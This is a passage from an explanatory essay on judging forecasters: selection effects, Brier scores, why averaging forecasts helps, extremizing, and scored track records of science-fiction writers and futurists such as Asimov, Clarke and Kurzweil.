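Sorting forecasts by what the forecaster said is also safe, because that was fixed before anyone knew the outcome. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends this and gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday on some days. If the manager reviews only those days, the demand forecasts will look too low even if they were as good as possible. The manager should instead take all the days with a forecast of, say, about 100 boxes and check whether demand averaged about 100.

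### When a bold hit does count

A correct bold prediction deserves more credit than a correct timid one if people without skill would hardly ever make the bold one. In that case, correctly naming the day of a large earthquake is far more impressive than correctly saying there won't be one. But if some people without skill name earthquake dates all the time, a correct call is much weaker evidence of skill.

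According to Denrell, Liu and Maslach's *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders* (2022), how much a success reveals about skill depends on how many times more likely skilled people are to achieve it than unskilled people. If half of skilled people and 5% of unskilled people succeed at something, and the two groups are equally large, then 91% of those who succeed are skilled. In the crash example, the unskilled forecasters were more likely to succeed, because the alarmists were certain to call the crash and each careful economist had a 5% chance.

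The first thing to check is therefore how many false alarms a forecaster has raised. In the example, checking whether each person had also predicted a crash the year before would rule out all ten alarmists. The four or five people left would be a more promising group, but they came from a field of 90, and some may have been lucky.

False alarms are easier to count if the forecaster gave a probability and a date. "A crash is coming" can never be proved wrong because it has no date, and a vague use of probabilities is nearly as safe. A forecaster who says 40% can claim credit if a recession comes and avoid blame if it doesn't. FT Alphaville mocks this as the "40 per cent rule", which Nouriel Roubini, the economist famous for warning of the 2008 crisis, used in 2010 for the chance of another American recession. Scoring every such forecast removes this advantage. If a recession follows one such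 forecast in ten, saying 40% each time gives an average Brier score of 0.18, twice as bad as the 0.09 from saying 10%.

Several correct predictions are stronger evidence of skill than one if they are unrelated. If each hit is twice as likely for a skilled forecaster as for an unskilled one, three independent hits are eight times as likely. But someone who expects house prices to collapse may also predict bank failures and a recession, and if the first happens the others may well follow, so the three hits are little more evidence than one. The same is true of authors who foresaw fast AI progress and were then right about several of its consequences. Hits in opposite directions are more convincing, because someone who always predicts decline won't predict a recovery. Denrell says that even two correct bold predictions are probably a fluke.

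A forecaster's reasons can provide further evidence. FT Alphaville defends Roubini by pointing to his 2006 speech to the International Monetary Fund, in which he argued that a fall in housing would spread through the financial system. Each step in an argument like that is a further prediction that readers can check. If a forecaster predicts that a housing collapse will cause a recession, and an oil shock causes one instead, the forecaster was right about the recession, but the outcome doesn't support the reasoning.

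Good reasons don't guarantee good forecasts. Meredith Whitney, an analyst who had become famous for a warning about banks, predicted in 2010 that many American towns and cities would default on their debts. The wave of defaults never came. The journalist Henry Blodget had defended her warning as valuable whether or not it came true, because it got people to look at the towns' finances. He may have been right, but anyone who sold their bonds because of her record on banks made a mistake.

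Denrell doesn't dismiss every celebrated forecaster. He told an interviewer that Nate Silver, who correctly forecast the winner in all 50 states in the 2012 American presidential election, "seems like a good predictor to me". He explained that Silver was saying much the same as others, but more precisely, rather than going boldly against the crowd. Most of the states were never in doubt, so getting all 50 right is less remarkable than it sounds. But Silver had published a probability for each state before the vote, so anyone could score all 50 forecasts.

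## How averaging forecasts reduces error

Averaging everybody's forecasts doesn't require working out who is skilled, and the result never has a worse Brier score than the average of the individual forecasters' scores. A little algebra shows why, and how large the advantage is.

### Why the average beats the typical forecaster

Suppose three people forecast how many guests will come to a wedding. They say 80, 95 and 140, and 100 guests come. The mean forecast is 105.

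| Forecast | Squared distance from the outcome (100) | Squared distance from the mean forecast (105) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 400 | 625 |
| 95 | 25 | 100 |
| 140 | 1,600 | 1,225 |
| Average | 675 | 650 |

The mean forecast missed by 5, so its squared error is 25, which is also 675 − 650. The 650 is the *diversity* of the forecasts, meaning the average squared distance of individual forecasts from their mean. The same subtraction works for any forecasts and any outcome:

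squared error of the mean = average squared error of the members − diversity

To see why, call one person's forecast *x*, the mean forecast *m* and the outcome *T*. The person's error splits into the distance from their forecast to the mean and the distance from the mean to the outcome:

*x* − *T* = (*x* − *m*) + (*m* − *T*)

Squaring both sides gives

(*x* − *T*)² = (*x* − *m*)² + 2(*x* − *m*)(*m* − *T*) + (*m* − *T*)²

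Averaging this over all the forecasters eliminates the middle term, because the deviations above the mean exactly balance those below it. The forecasters' average squared error therefore equals the diversity plus the squared error of the mean. Economists call this Scott Page's diversity prediction theorem. Diversity is an average of squares, so it can't be negative. The squared error of the mean therefore can't exceed the forecasters' average squared error, and it is smaller if any two forecasters disagree.

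The identity also applies to probabilities, since the outcome of a yes-or-no question is 1 or 0. Suppose three people put the chance of an event at 50%, 80% and 95%. Their mean is 75%, and the diversity of their forecasts is 0.035.

| | If the event happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Typical-forecaster score | 0.0975 | 0.5975 |
| Score of the mean forecast | 0.0625 | 0.5625 |
| Difference | 0.035 | 0.035 |

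The difference is the same either way because diversity depends only on the forecasts. Anyone who has the three forecasts can therefore calculate, before the event, exactly how much better the mean will score than a randomly chosen forecaster would on average.

### What the identity leaves open

At the wedding, the mean tied with the best forecaster, who said 95, without anyone having to identify that person. The mean won't always do as well as the best forecaster. If 95 guests had come, that person would have been exactly right and the mean would have missed by 10. In the probability example, the mean does much worse than the 95% forecast if the event happens and much worse than the 50% forecast if it doesn't.

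The mean may be less accurate than most of the individual forecasts. *Wisdom of crowds* (Reia and Fontanari, 2020) describes a survey of 39 economists in which about 85% came closer to the truth than their mean did. Four of them made forecasts that were wildly off, which pulled the mean away from the majority's fairly good forecasts. The identity still held, because those four also made the group's average squared error enormous.

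More disagreement does not necessarily make the average more accurate, so it is not worth seeking for its own sake. If the wedding guest who said 140 had said 200, diversity would have risen from 650 to 2,850, but the average squared error would have risen more, from 675 to 3,475. The mean would have missed by 25 instead of 5. In economists' forecasts of the size of the American economy, Reia and Fontanari found that the average tended to be less accurate when the economists disagreed more. The correlation between disagreement and error was 0.31 for the current quarter and 0.14 for a year ahead. A likely reason is that economists both disagree more and make larger errors when the economy is hard to predict.

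How much averaging appears to help also depends on how one measures error. If three forecasts are too high by 10, 20 and 60, their mean is too high by 30. The average miss of the three forecasts is also 30, so averaging doesn't reduce absolute error. It does reduce squared error, but only because squaring gives so much weight to the miss of 60. Averaging reduces absolute error when some forecasts are too high and others too low, because their errors cancel.

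### Errors that forecasters have in common

Averaging cancels less error when forecasters tend to make the same errors. Suppose *n* forecasters are equally good and unbiased, meaning that each one's errors average zero over many questions. Let *v* be the variance (average squared size) of one forecaster's error. Let *r* be the correlation between any two forecasters' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone makes the same error every time.

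The variance of the sum of *n* errors contains *n* variances of size *v*, and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of size *rv* for the pairs. Averaging divides the sum by *n*, so it divides the variance by *n*²:

error variance of the average = *v* × (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

The table gives the result as a share of one forecaster's error variance.

| Forecasters | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
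| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| 5 | 20% | 36% | 60% | 84% |
| 10 | 10% | 28% | 55% | 82% |
| Infinitely many | 0% | 20% | 50% | 80% |

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten forecasts leaves 55% of one forecaster's error variance. Adding more forecasters cannot bring it below 50%, the level reached by averaging two forecasts with uncorrelated errors. That 50% is *shared error*, which the forecasters have in common and averaging cannot remove. If they also share a bias, such as always expecting too little growth, the square of that bias adds to the mean squared error.

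Adding forecasters who think differently can reduce error more than simply adding more forecasters. If all the forecasters are equally accurate, averaging two whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 works as well as averaging five whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. Adding a less accurate forecaster can even improve the average more than adding a more accurate one. Averaging two equally accurate forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 leaves 90% of the error variance of one forecaster. Replacing one of them with somebody whose error variance is twice as large, but whose errors are unrelated to the other's, leaves 75%. Petropoulos and colleagues likewise recommend combining statistical methods whose errors are not highly correlated. They note that the top entries in the M4 Competition, a large contest between forecasting methods, combined several methods.

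Before the outcome is known, people can measure how much forecasters disagree but not how much error they share. When a group agrees closely, its members may all know the answer or may all have made the same mistake, as most forecasters of AI progress did in 2025 and 2026, and nobody can tell which from the forecasts alone.

### Football fans

In a contest called ProbabilitySports, thousands of people gave probabilities for American professional football games, and the organisers scored them with a version of the Brier score in which higher is better. In *How and When to Listen to the Crowd*, Reeves and Pennock averaged the 2004 season's forecasts within randomly chosen groups of different sizes. Single players and groups of two scored well below zero on average, while groups of three or more scored above zero.

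| Average score of | Share of individual players who did better |
|---|---|
| One random player | 64% |
| Groups of five | 16% |
| Groups of ten | 5% |
| Everyone | 0.27% (6 of 2,231) |

Some players did so badly that 64% of the players beat the players' average score. Most of the improvement came from the first few people added to a group, as expected from the formula. With a correlation of 0.5, for example, ten forecasters give nine-tenths of the improvement that an infinite crowd would.

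Reeves and Pennock conclude that players who have nine other random forecasts should ignore those forecasts only if they believe they are among the top 5% of players. Even some of the six players who beat the whole crowd were probably just lucky. Reeves and Pennock also warn that averaging with friends may help less than averaging with strangers, because friends may have the same information.

### Economists, and the crowd's reputation

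Averaging looks less effective when the forecasters are professional economists. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari (2022), in *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators*, used a quarterly survey published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, with records going back to 1968. The survey asks economists to forecast indicators such as output, inflation and unemployment for the current quarter and each of the next four. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari treated every combination of indicator, date and forecasting distance as a separate contest, which gave them 15,455 contests with an average of 35 economists in each.

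| Forecast | Average error, as a share of the true value |
|---|---|
| The winner of each contest, known only afterwards | 15% |
| The mean or median of the economists | about 20% |
| An economist picked at random | 22% |
| A standard statistical model | 31% |

The figures for the random economist and the model come from the 13,893 contests with enough earlier data to fit the model, which extended patterns from the previous 12 quarters.

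The improvement from 22% to 20% is small, which may be because the economists' errors were highly correlated. If the correlation formula held roughly here, a reduction of that size with 35 forecasters would imply a correlation of about 0.8, making the whole panel worth little more than one independent economist. This calculation is rough, but the result is plausible because economists study the same published data and tend to miss the same turning points.

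Siqueira Neto and Fontanari conclude more broadly that the "wisdom of crowds" probably owes its fame to selective attention. The best-known example is a contest at a country fair in Plymouth in 1906, where 787 people guessed the weight of an ox and their mean guess came within a pound of its weight of 1,198 pounds. Crowds are rarely that accurate. In three other experiments, the average guess was off by 1.8% for the length of a paper strip, 16.5% for the number of candies in a jar and 28.4% for the number of pages in a book. The economists' average came within 5% of the truth in 58% of the contests but missed by more than 10% in 28% of them.

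They are probably right about the fame. Writers who retell the ox story and leave out the book are choosing an example because it succeeded, as people do when they remember only the economist who predicted the crash. A crowd deserves no more credit than a person for one astonishing success.

But the case for averaging doesn't depend on the ox example. Someone who needs an inflation forecast can get the 20% error with the same effort as the 22% error. To get the 15% error, they would have to know before each contest which of about 35 economists would win, which may well depend on luck.

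The study also reports that the mean beat every economist in only 1.5% of contests, and the median did so in 2.6%. Beating everyone is a very hard test. In the earlier study of 8,650 contests from the same survey, Reia and Fontanari replaced the economists with simulated forecasters whose errors were independent and scattered evenly around the truth. Even the average of this ideal crowd beat all of its members only 16.3% of the time. How often the average beat most of the members is more informative. It did so 99.8% of the time for the simulated crowd and 66.8% for the real one.

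Correlated errors would produce much the same results as bias, although both papers take results like these as evidence that the economists were biased. If all the economists miss a recession one year and a recovery another year, their average will do badly in both years, even though they may have no lasting bias. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari also reason that if errors cancelled out, crowds with lopsided sets of forecasts should do worse, and they find almost no such relationship, with a correlation of 0.03. This test is weaker because forecasts can be spread perfectly evenly around the wrong number.

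About 3% of contests account for at least three percentage points of the crowd's 20% average error in the table. The crowd's error exceeded 100% in these contests, probably because the true figure was close to zero. The contests are also far from independent, because five of them concern the same indicator in the same quarter and a single recession affects most of the 20 indicators at once. These problems don't support the crowd's reputation for uncanny accuracy, but they make the gap between 20% and 22% a poor guide to how much averaging would reduce error on other kinds of question.

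### Mean, median and odds

So far "averaging" has mostly meant taking the mean, but some other ways to combine probabilities use *odds*, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Forecasts of 50%, 80% and 95% correspond to odds of 1, 4 and 19. The product of these odds is 76, and its cube root, about 4.24, is the *geometric mean of the odds*. This converts back to a probability of 4.24/5.24, or 81%. To *extremize* a forecast is to move it away from 50%, for instance by raising its odds to a power greater than one. Raising 4.24 to the power 1.5 gives 8.72, or a probability of 90%.

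| Method | Pooled forecast | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 75% | 0.063 | 0.563 |
| Median | 80% | 0.040 | 0.640 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 81% | 0.036 | 0.655 |
| The same, extremized | 90% | 0.011 | 0.805 |

If the event doesn't happen, the typical-forecaster score in this example is 0.598, and every method except the mean does worse. The identity's guarantee covers only the mean, so the other methods are justified only if they are more accurate over many questions. Here the extremized forecast has a better expected score than the mean if the true chance is above about 82%, the midpoint between the two forecasts.

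One absurd forecast can't move the median far. If the guest who said 140 had typed 1,400 by mistake, the mean would have risen to 525 and the median would have stayed at 95. The median is also always at least as close to the truth as half of the forecasts, because those on the other side of it from the truth are no closer. In the economists' contests, however, the median was more accurate than the mean only 50.4% of the time.

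The geometric mean of odds gives more influence to forecasts near 0% or 100%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues against it with an example in which two experts put the chance of something at 1% and 10%, and the person asking knows nothing about the subject or about which expert to trust. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.2% and the ordinary mean gives 5.5%. If one expert is exactly right and the other is mistaken, and each is equally likely to be the one who is right, the chance is the average of 1% and 10%, or 5.5%. The geometric mean makes more sense if the expert who said 1% has evidence that the other lacks.

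In the football contest, Reeves and Pennock found that the ordinary mean beat every alternative they tried, including a family of methods based on odds. They found some evidence that a method based on odds did better when they averaged only the best players, but this requires identifying those players beforehand. Few football games are close to certain, so the geometric mean's strengths may have mattered little in this contest. In the forecasts of world events described below, averaging on a similar stretched scale did better than averaging the probabilities.

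### Why an average can be too timid

A pooled forecast may need to be more extreme than most of the individual forecasts, because the forecasters may have different information. In *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, Satopää gives the example of two doctors who each put the chance that a patient is healthy at 90%, one after seeing only a scan and the other after seeing only a blood test. Every kind of average gives 90%, but a doctor who saw both reassuring results would be more confident than that.

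How much more confident we should be depends on how common good health is among such patients. If 80% of them are healthy, or odds of 4 to 1, and the two tests pick up unrelated signs of illness, then each doctor's result multiplies the odds by 2.25, from 4 to 9. Both results together multiply them by 2.25 twice, to 20.25, a probability of 95%. If only half are healthy, the same calculation gives 99%.

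The same thing happens with forecasts of a quantity. Suppose two analysts forecast how far sales will rise above their usual level. Both have read a report that points to a rise of 4. One also knows something that adds 2, and the other knows something unrelated that adds 6, so they forecast 6 and 10. Someone who knew all three facts would forecast 12. The mean is only 8, because averaging keeps the full effect of the shared report but halves the effect of each analyst's private knowledge. Satopää proves that the mean of such forecasts is always underconfident. Even if each forecaster is *calibrated*, so that events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time, the mean will be too close to the *base rate*, the forecast someone with no particular information would make.

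Extremizing therefore means moving the forecast away from the base rate, which may not be 50%. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. If forecasters there give an average of 30%, they have seen signs of rain, and combining their separate evidence should raise the forecast. Extremizing away from 50% with a power of 1.5 would lower it to 22%, while applying the same power to the change from the base rate would raise it to 46%. The combined forecast in the doctors' case can also move towards 50%. If 95% of such patients are healthy, each doctor's forecast of 90% is evidence of illness, and the right combined forecast is about 81%.

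Lichtendahl and colleagues also show that the push should be smaller when the forecasters share information, and that it's sometimes better to pull the average back towards the base rate. If both doctors had looked at the same scan, the second doctor's 90% would add almost nothing. They tested a method that accounts for shared information, and it combined several computer models' predictions of mortgage defaults and defective used cars more accurately than existing methods did.

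### Telling information from noise

Whether to push the average outward depends on why the forecasters disagree. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) separate three influences on a forecaster's accuracy. *Bias* is a systematic tendency to forecast too high or too low. *Information* is the variation in someone's forecasts that correlates with outcomes, and *noise* is the variation that doesn't. They illustrate these with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters estimate the chance of two heads.

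| Forecaster | Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only the base rate | Always 25% | 0.188 |
| Biased: thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time | Always 36% | 0.200 |
| Informed: has seen one of the two tosses | 0% or 50% | 0.125 |
| Noisy: has seen an unrelated toss and thinks it counts | 0% or 50% | 0.250 |

The informed and the noisy forecasters make the same forecasts equally often, though one has half the average score of the other. Suppose two forecasters both say 50%. If each has seen a different one of the two tosses, both tosses were heads and the right forecast is 100%. If both have seen unrelated tosses, the right forecast is the base rate, 25%. The mean is 50% either way. Raising it would greatly improve the forecast for the informed pair and worsen it for the noisy pair, and we can't tell from the two forecasts alone which pair made them.

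Past outcomes can help distinguish information from noise, because over many questions informed forecasts line up with events better than noisy ones do. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues applied this idea to four years of forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a research team whose volunteers forecast world events in tournaments sponsored by the research arm of the US intelligence agencies. They first looked at forecasts made a month before each question closed by people who had no training and worked alone. Averaging these people's probabilities reduced noise, which improved the expected Brier score by about 0.07. It also increased bias and discarded information, which worsened the score by about 0.02, for a net improvement of about 0.05.

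The extra bias arises because probabilities stop at 0% and 100%. Noise can raise a forecast of 97% by at most three points but can lower it by far more, so the mean of many noisy forecasts is too close to 50%. Satopää and colleagues removed nearly all of this bias by averaging on a stretched scale with no endpoints, much as the geometric mean of odds does, and converting the result back to a probability.

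Pushing the average forecast toward 0% or 100% helped more in some settings than in others. People who worked alone had separate pieces of information, so a method that tried to combine them did better than plain averaging. Among people who had discussed the questions in teams, most of the remaining disagreement was noise, and the same method treated some of that noise as information. The benefit also depended on how far away the event was. Months ahead, few people know anything special about how a war or an election will turn out, but as the date approaches, news comes out and some forecasters notice things that others have missed.

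For superforecasters, there were no statistically significant differences between the methods that needed no past results. Satopää and colleagues suggest that superforecasters had already found most of the useful public information, so pooling their forecasts could do little besides remove noise. Someone with a group of well-informed forecasters who talk to one another can therefore take a simple average without losing much accuracy.

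For everyone else, earlier questions are the best guide to how far to push the pooled forecast. Satopää and colleagues tested this by fitting a correction to all the questions but one, trying it on the remaining question, and repeating this for each question. The correction could move the pooled forecast up or down as well as outward. On its own, it did about as well as more complicated methods that also gave extra weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records. But it sometimes added noise to forecasts made long before the event, especially for untrained teams, which had the least data. A correction that worked on a few dozen past questions may only have fitted chance patterns in their outcomes.

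Among the methods that didn't need past results, prediction markets did best in the one year that allowed a fair comparison. In these markets, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, which gives anyone with private information a reason to trade on it and move the price. Markets are expensive to run, and Satopää and colleagues suggest getting some of the same benefit more cheaply by changing what forecasters know before averaging their forecasts. For distant events, an organiser can give everyone the relevant base rates to reduce bias, then average on the stretched scale to reduce noise. For nearer events, the organiser can share each person's information with all the others before asking for their forecasts.

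## Scoring many authors to find how accurate forecasts usually are

Averaging works when several people forecast the same event, but people who write books and essays about the future seldom do. One writes about telephones and another about mining the sea, usually decades ahead and without giving a probability, so their forecasts can't be averaged. A researcher can still measure how often such writers are right, which is what Cowen's challenge to Karnofsky called for. A Brier score requires probabilities, so most studies of this kind report a *hit rate*, the share of a writer's settled predictions that came true.

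### Building the baseline

It's easy to get a misleading hit rate for authors in general. A fair procedure has five steps.

1. Choose the authors by a rule that ignores how accurate they were, and report on everyone the rule picks. This removes selection on the outcome.
2. Collect all of each author's checkable predictions, or a random sample if there are too many. Otherwise the list will consist of the predictions people remember, which are mostly brilliant hits and ridiculous misses.
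3. Score correctness and difficulty separately, so that easy predictions can't pass for foresight. The people judging difficulty should ideally not know what happened, because events look more predictable afterwards.
4. Work out a hit rate for each author, then average the authors. If all the predictions go into one pile, whoever wrote the most will dominate the result.
5. Report how much the authors differ as well as their average. A reader who sees only the average may expect every author to be close to it.

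Going back to the full texts also catches predictions that people misremember. In 1970 an article in Life magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine as intelligent as an average person would exist within three to eight years. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced early AI forecasts to their sources, reports that Minsky vehemently denied having said it. The article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong. The famous quotation is a poor guide to what researchers of the time expected. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 42% thought computers with adult human intelligence were more than 50 years away, and only 27% expected them within 20 years.

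### Three science-fiction writers

Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, followed most of this procedure. He wanted authors who had predicted things a bit like advances in AI, had probably thought about them reasonably hard, and weren't famous for having been right. He vaguely remembered the phrase "Big Three" of science fiction, looked it up, and used the names he found: Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He glanced at a few articles about their predictions to see whether the predictions were relevant, but says he didn't try anyone else and discard the results.

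He then hired Arb Research, a consultancy, which gathered 475 files covering about a third of the three men's nonfiction. Arb searched these for predictions by computer and by hand, and left out the writers' fiction. Arb and its contractors marked each prediction as right, wrong, or in between (ambiguous or a near miss). Arb also rated difficulty from 1 to 5, where 1 was something already generally known, 3 was speculation in line with current trends, and 5 was a prescient claim with no trend to go on. It offered readers $5 for each spreadsheet cell they helped correct.

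Karnofsky's main figures cover predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. Many of these had no date, and Arb generally gave them the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions. The hit rates exclude ambiguous cases and near misses. "Difficult" means a rating of 4 or 5.

| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate | Hit rate on difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
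| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% (1 of 17) |

In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents and books on their telephone screens. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke thought in 1949 that robot explorers would be all over Mars by 1983. Heinlein predicted in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that they would have conquered it, along with cancer and tooth decay, so one of his two predictions about the cold was bound to be right.

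Asimov got nearly half of his detailed and often surprising predictions right, fifty years ahead. Heinlein got about a third right, including only one of the difficult ones. Karnofsky calls Asimov's record quite impressive and Heinlein's unserious. Someone who had studied only Asimov might have concluded that long-range forecasts deserve a good deal of trust, while someone who had studied only Heinlein might have given up on them.

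The average of the three hit rates is 41%. Pooling all 389 settled predictions gives 44%, because Clarke made 71% of them. If Clarke and Heinlein had swapped the number of predictions they made but kept their hit rates, the pooled rate would have been 36%, while the average of the three rates would still have been 41%.

The 41% average is a very uncertain estimate for this kind of author. The three hit rates have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, which gives their average a standard error of 8/√3, or 4.6 points. With only three authors, a 95% confidence interval extends 4.3 standard errors either way, from about 21% to 61%. For the difficult predictions, the same calculation gives an interval wider than the whole range from 0% to 100%. Scoring more authors would narrow these intervals, whereas finding more of Clarke's predictions would hardly change them.

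The difficulty ratings are also a little suspicious. Difficult predictions should come true less often than easy ones, but Asimov and Clarke both did better on the difficult ones. This may be chance, since the numbers are small. It may also be hindsight, because the raters knew how the world had turned out, and it is hard to call a failed prediction "prescient". The ratings were also debatable. Arb downgraded Clarke's 1964 prediction that satellites would let people contact friends anywhere on Earth to a 3, and Karnofsky disagreed.

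Judging whether a prediction came true was also tricky. Leech, who worked on the project at Arb, often smirked at a claim and then realised that it was true under a different name. Arb also made errors in the author's favour. Heinlein had predicted that a giant radar net and an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft across a continent. Arb's published data marked this as right until a reader objected that it was wrong, and Arb then changed it to ambiguous.

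Another reader doubted that the choice of authors was neutral, since classic science fiction writers may have stayed famous partly because their imagined futures aged well. That could have raised the hit rates somewhat, but it is a much weaker kind of selection than picking people for one celebrated prediction.

### Futurists from a Wikipedia list

The programmer Dan Luu (2022) also chose authors by a rule that ignored accuracy, but found nearly the opposite. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, left out six who lacked suitable predictions, and reviewed the other eight. Only three had made enough clear predictions for him to calculate a percentage. The inventor Ray Kurzweil got 7% right, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business author Patrick Dixon 10%, an average of about 7%. Four others had made few checkable predictions, and Luu found none that had come true.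 Counting those four as zeros would lower the average to 3%.

Part of the gap between 7% and 41% comes from differences in scoring. Luu judges predictions as written, so he counts near misses as wrong, and he accuses Karnofsky of "rounding up" by leaving them out. Counting everything in Arb's middle category as wrong lowers Asimov's hit rate to 35%, Clarke's to 40% and Heinlein's to 28%, and the average to 34%. That is too harsh, because some of those predictions really were ambiguous.

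Luu also disputes some of the predictions that Arb marked as right. One was a string of questions about whether computers would make professional sport too predictable, which doesn't predict anything. Another said that something "may well" happen, which can't turn out false. A third said that the effects of waste and pollution would become more apparent, which only continued an existing trend. These complaints are fair, but Luu accepts that the three novelists still score well above his futurists once near misses count against them.

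The rest of the gap probably comes from who the authors were. A selection rule that ignores accuracy can still pick unusual people, and a list of famous futurists will include many who became famous for bold claims. Luu found that the futurists tended to apply one or two big ideas, such as ever-accelerating growth, to subjects they knew little about. Therefore, 7% is a better starting point than 41% when another professional futurist predicts a revolution.

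For contrast, Luu looked at people whose predictions he remembered as good. One was the programmer Steve Yegge, who got 4.5 out of 9 for predictions made in 2004, or 7 to 8 if being roughly right was enough. Luu concluded that deep knowledge of a field separates good predictors from bad ones. That may be true, but his evidence is biased because he found the bad predictors with a neutral rule and the good ones by remembering their successes. He acknowledges this, and in Yegge's case he can partly answer it, because Yegge stayed accurate after Luu first noticed him.

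*Dan Luu on futurist predictions* (2022) objects to counting every prediction that isn't plainly true as false. If someone in 1960 predicted an unlikely event for 2010 and it happened in 2011, that is technically a miss, but a very different one from predicting something for 1965 that still hasn't happened. A commenter was annoyed that Luu criticises futurists for being too certain but refuses to grade any prediction containing "may". On reflection, the commenter granted that such predictions are less useful for a track record than either flat statements or probabilities.

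The underlying disagreement between Karnofsky and Luu was about AI. Karnofsky thinks that if novelists guessing off the cuff did this well, careful recent work on AI deserves to be taken seriously. Luu replies that adding probabilities to an argument doesn't help unless they come from real understanding. One commenter on *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy* thought that old predictions should hardly affect our view of a careful analysis, at least for readers who know enough to judge it. A hit rate is most useful to people who can't judge the argument. But apparent care isn't a reliable guide either. Kaku interviewed more than 150 scientists over ten years and explained in his book why earlier futurists had failed, yet his hit rate for that book was 3%.

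### One author, several hit rates

Several groups have scored Kurzweil's predictions, so his record shows how much a forecaster's score depends on the marking. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) split one of Kurzweil's books into 172 predictions about 2009 and asked volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. A separate group of volunteers made its own assessment. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 predictions Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2019.

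| Who scored Kurzweil | Predictions | Share counted as right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 about 2009 | 42% (true or weakly true) |
| A separate group of volunteers | About 2009 | 30% (true or weakly true) |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 about 2019 | 3% to 13% (true) |
| Luu | 59 from a list on Wikipedia | 7% |

The range from 3% to 13% comes from a single set of ratings. Luu had pointed out that adding up all the ratings made little sense because volunteers had skipped different questions, so *Dan Luu on futurist predictions* tried several ways of combining the ratings for each prediction. Three of the 105 predictions count as true if the average rating must be closer to "true" than to "weakly true", and 14 do if "true" only has to be the most common rating. "True" was the most common rating for a disputed prediction about cochlear implants,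 but many volunteers marked it false or weakly false, probably because they had different ideas of what "widely used" meant.

The count also depends on how scorers divide a text into separate predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's volunteers scored this as two predictions, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. Counted as one prediction, it would have been a miss. Commenters on *Assessing Kurzweil* noted that an author can make the same bet many times, for instance with separate predictions about the speed of laptops and of supercomputers.

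### Why a hit rate needs a measure of difficulty

The volunteers' top-rated prediction for 2019 was that a human underclass would still exist. Armstrong says this was less obvious in 1999 than it looks now, but the prediction hardly depended on Kurzweil's theory of accelerating technology. Luu found that most of Kurzweil's correct predictions were of this kind, and argues that an author should get credit for boldness only if some of the bold predictions come true.

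At the other extreme, Luu reports that the economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his settled public bets. Caplan mostly waits for someone to say something rash and then bets against it. His perfect score shows good judgment about other people's mistakes, but it is little evidence of whether anyone can foresee big changes, so Asimov's 44% may well be the greater achievement.

The same problem affects one of the best-known works of professional futurism. In 1967 the military strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had a panel of experts rate them and reported that fewer than half were good and timely. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, puts the figure at about 45%. The best-rated predictions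 included that businesses would use computers everywhere and that satellites would broadcast directly to homes, while the worst-rated included two about human hibernation.

Muehlhauser says it's hard to tell whether 45% is good, because nobody polled experts in 1967 on how likely each innovation seemed. Armstrong has the same difficulty with Kurzweil's predictions. He wrote that even a hit rate of 30% was much better than chance, but when a reader asked how to calculate the chance rate, he replied that this was a "subjective impression". Another reader remembered noting in the margins of Kurzweil's book, while in high school, whether they agreed with each prediction. If the book turned up, those notes would provide a real baseline, but they would reflect only one teenager's views.

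Karnofsky notices that authors often get 40% to 50% of their interesting predictions right. This may not reveal much about their foresight, since authors choose how bold to be. If Kahn and Wiener had added 100 certainties to their list, such as people still using money in 2000, their hit rate would have risen from 45% to about 73%.

Hit rates also don't measure how confident the authors were. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. The wording is ambiguous, but Muehlhauser thinks they expected about that share to come true. They put the odds for a separate list of "less likely" innovations at up to five to one, or 83%, so they presumably gave the main list a higher probability. If they had put 92.5% on every innovation and 45% came true, their average Brier score would be 0.47, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50%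 every time. Karnofsky responds that authors can be badly overconfident and still have worthwhile ideas about the future. That is reasonable, but readers then have to supply their own probabilities.

### A larger set of forecasts

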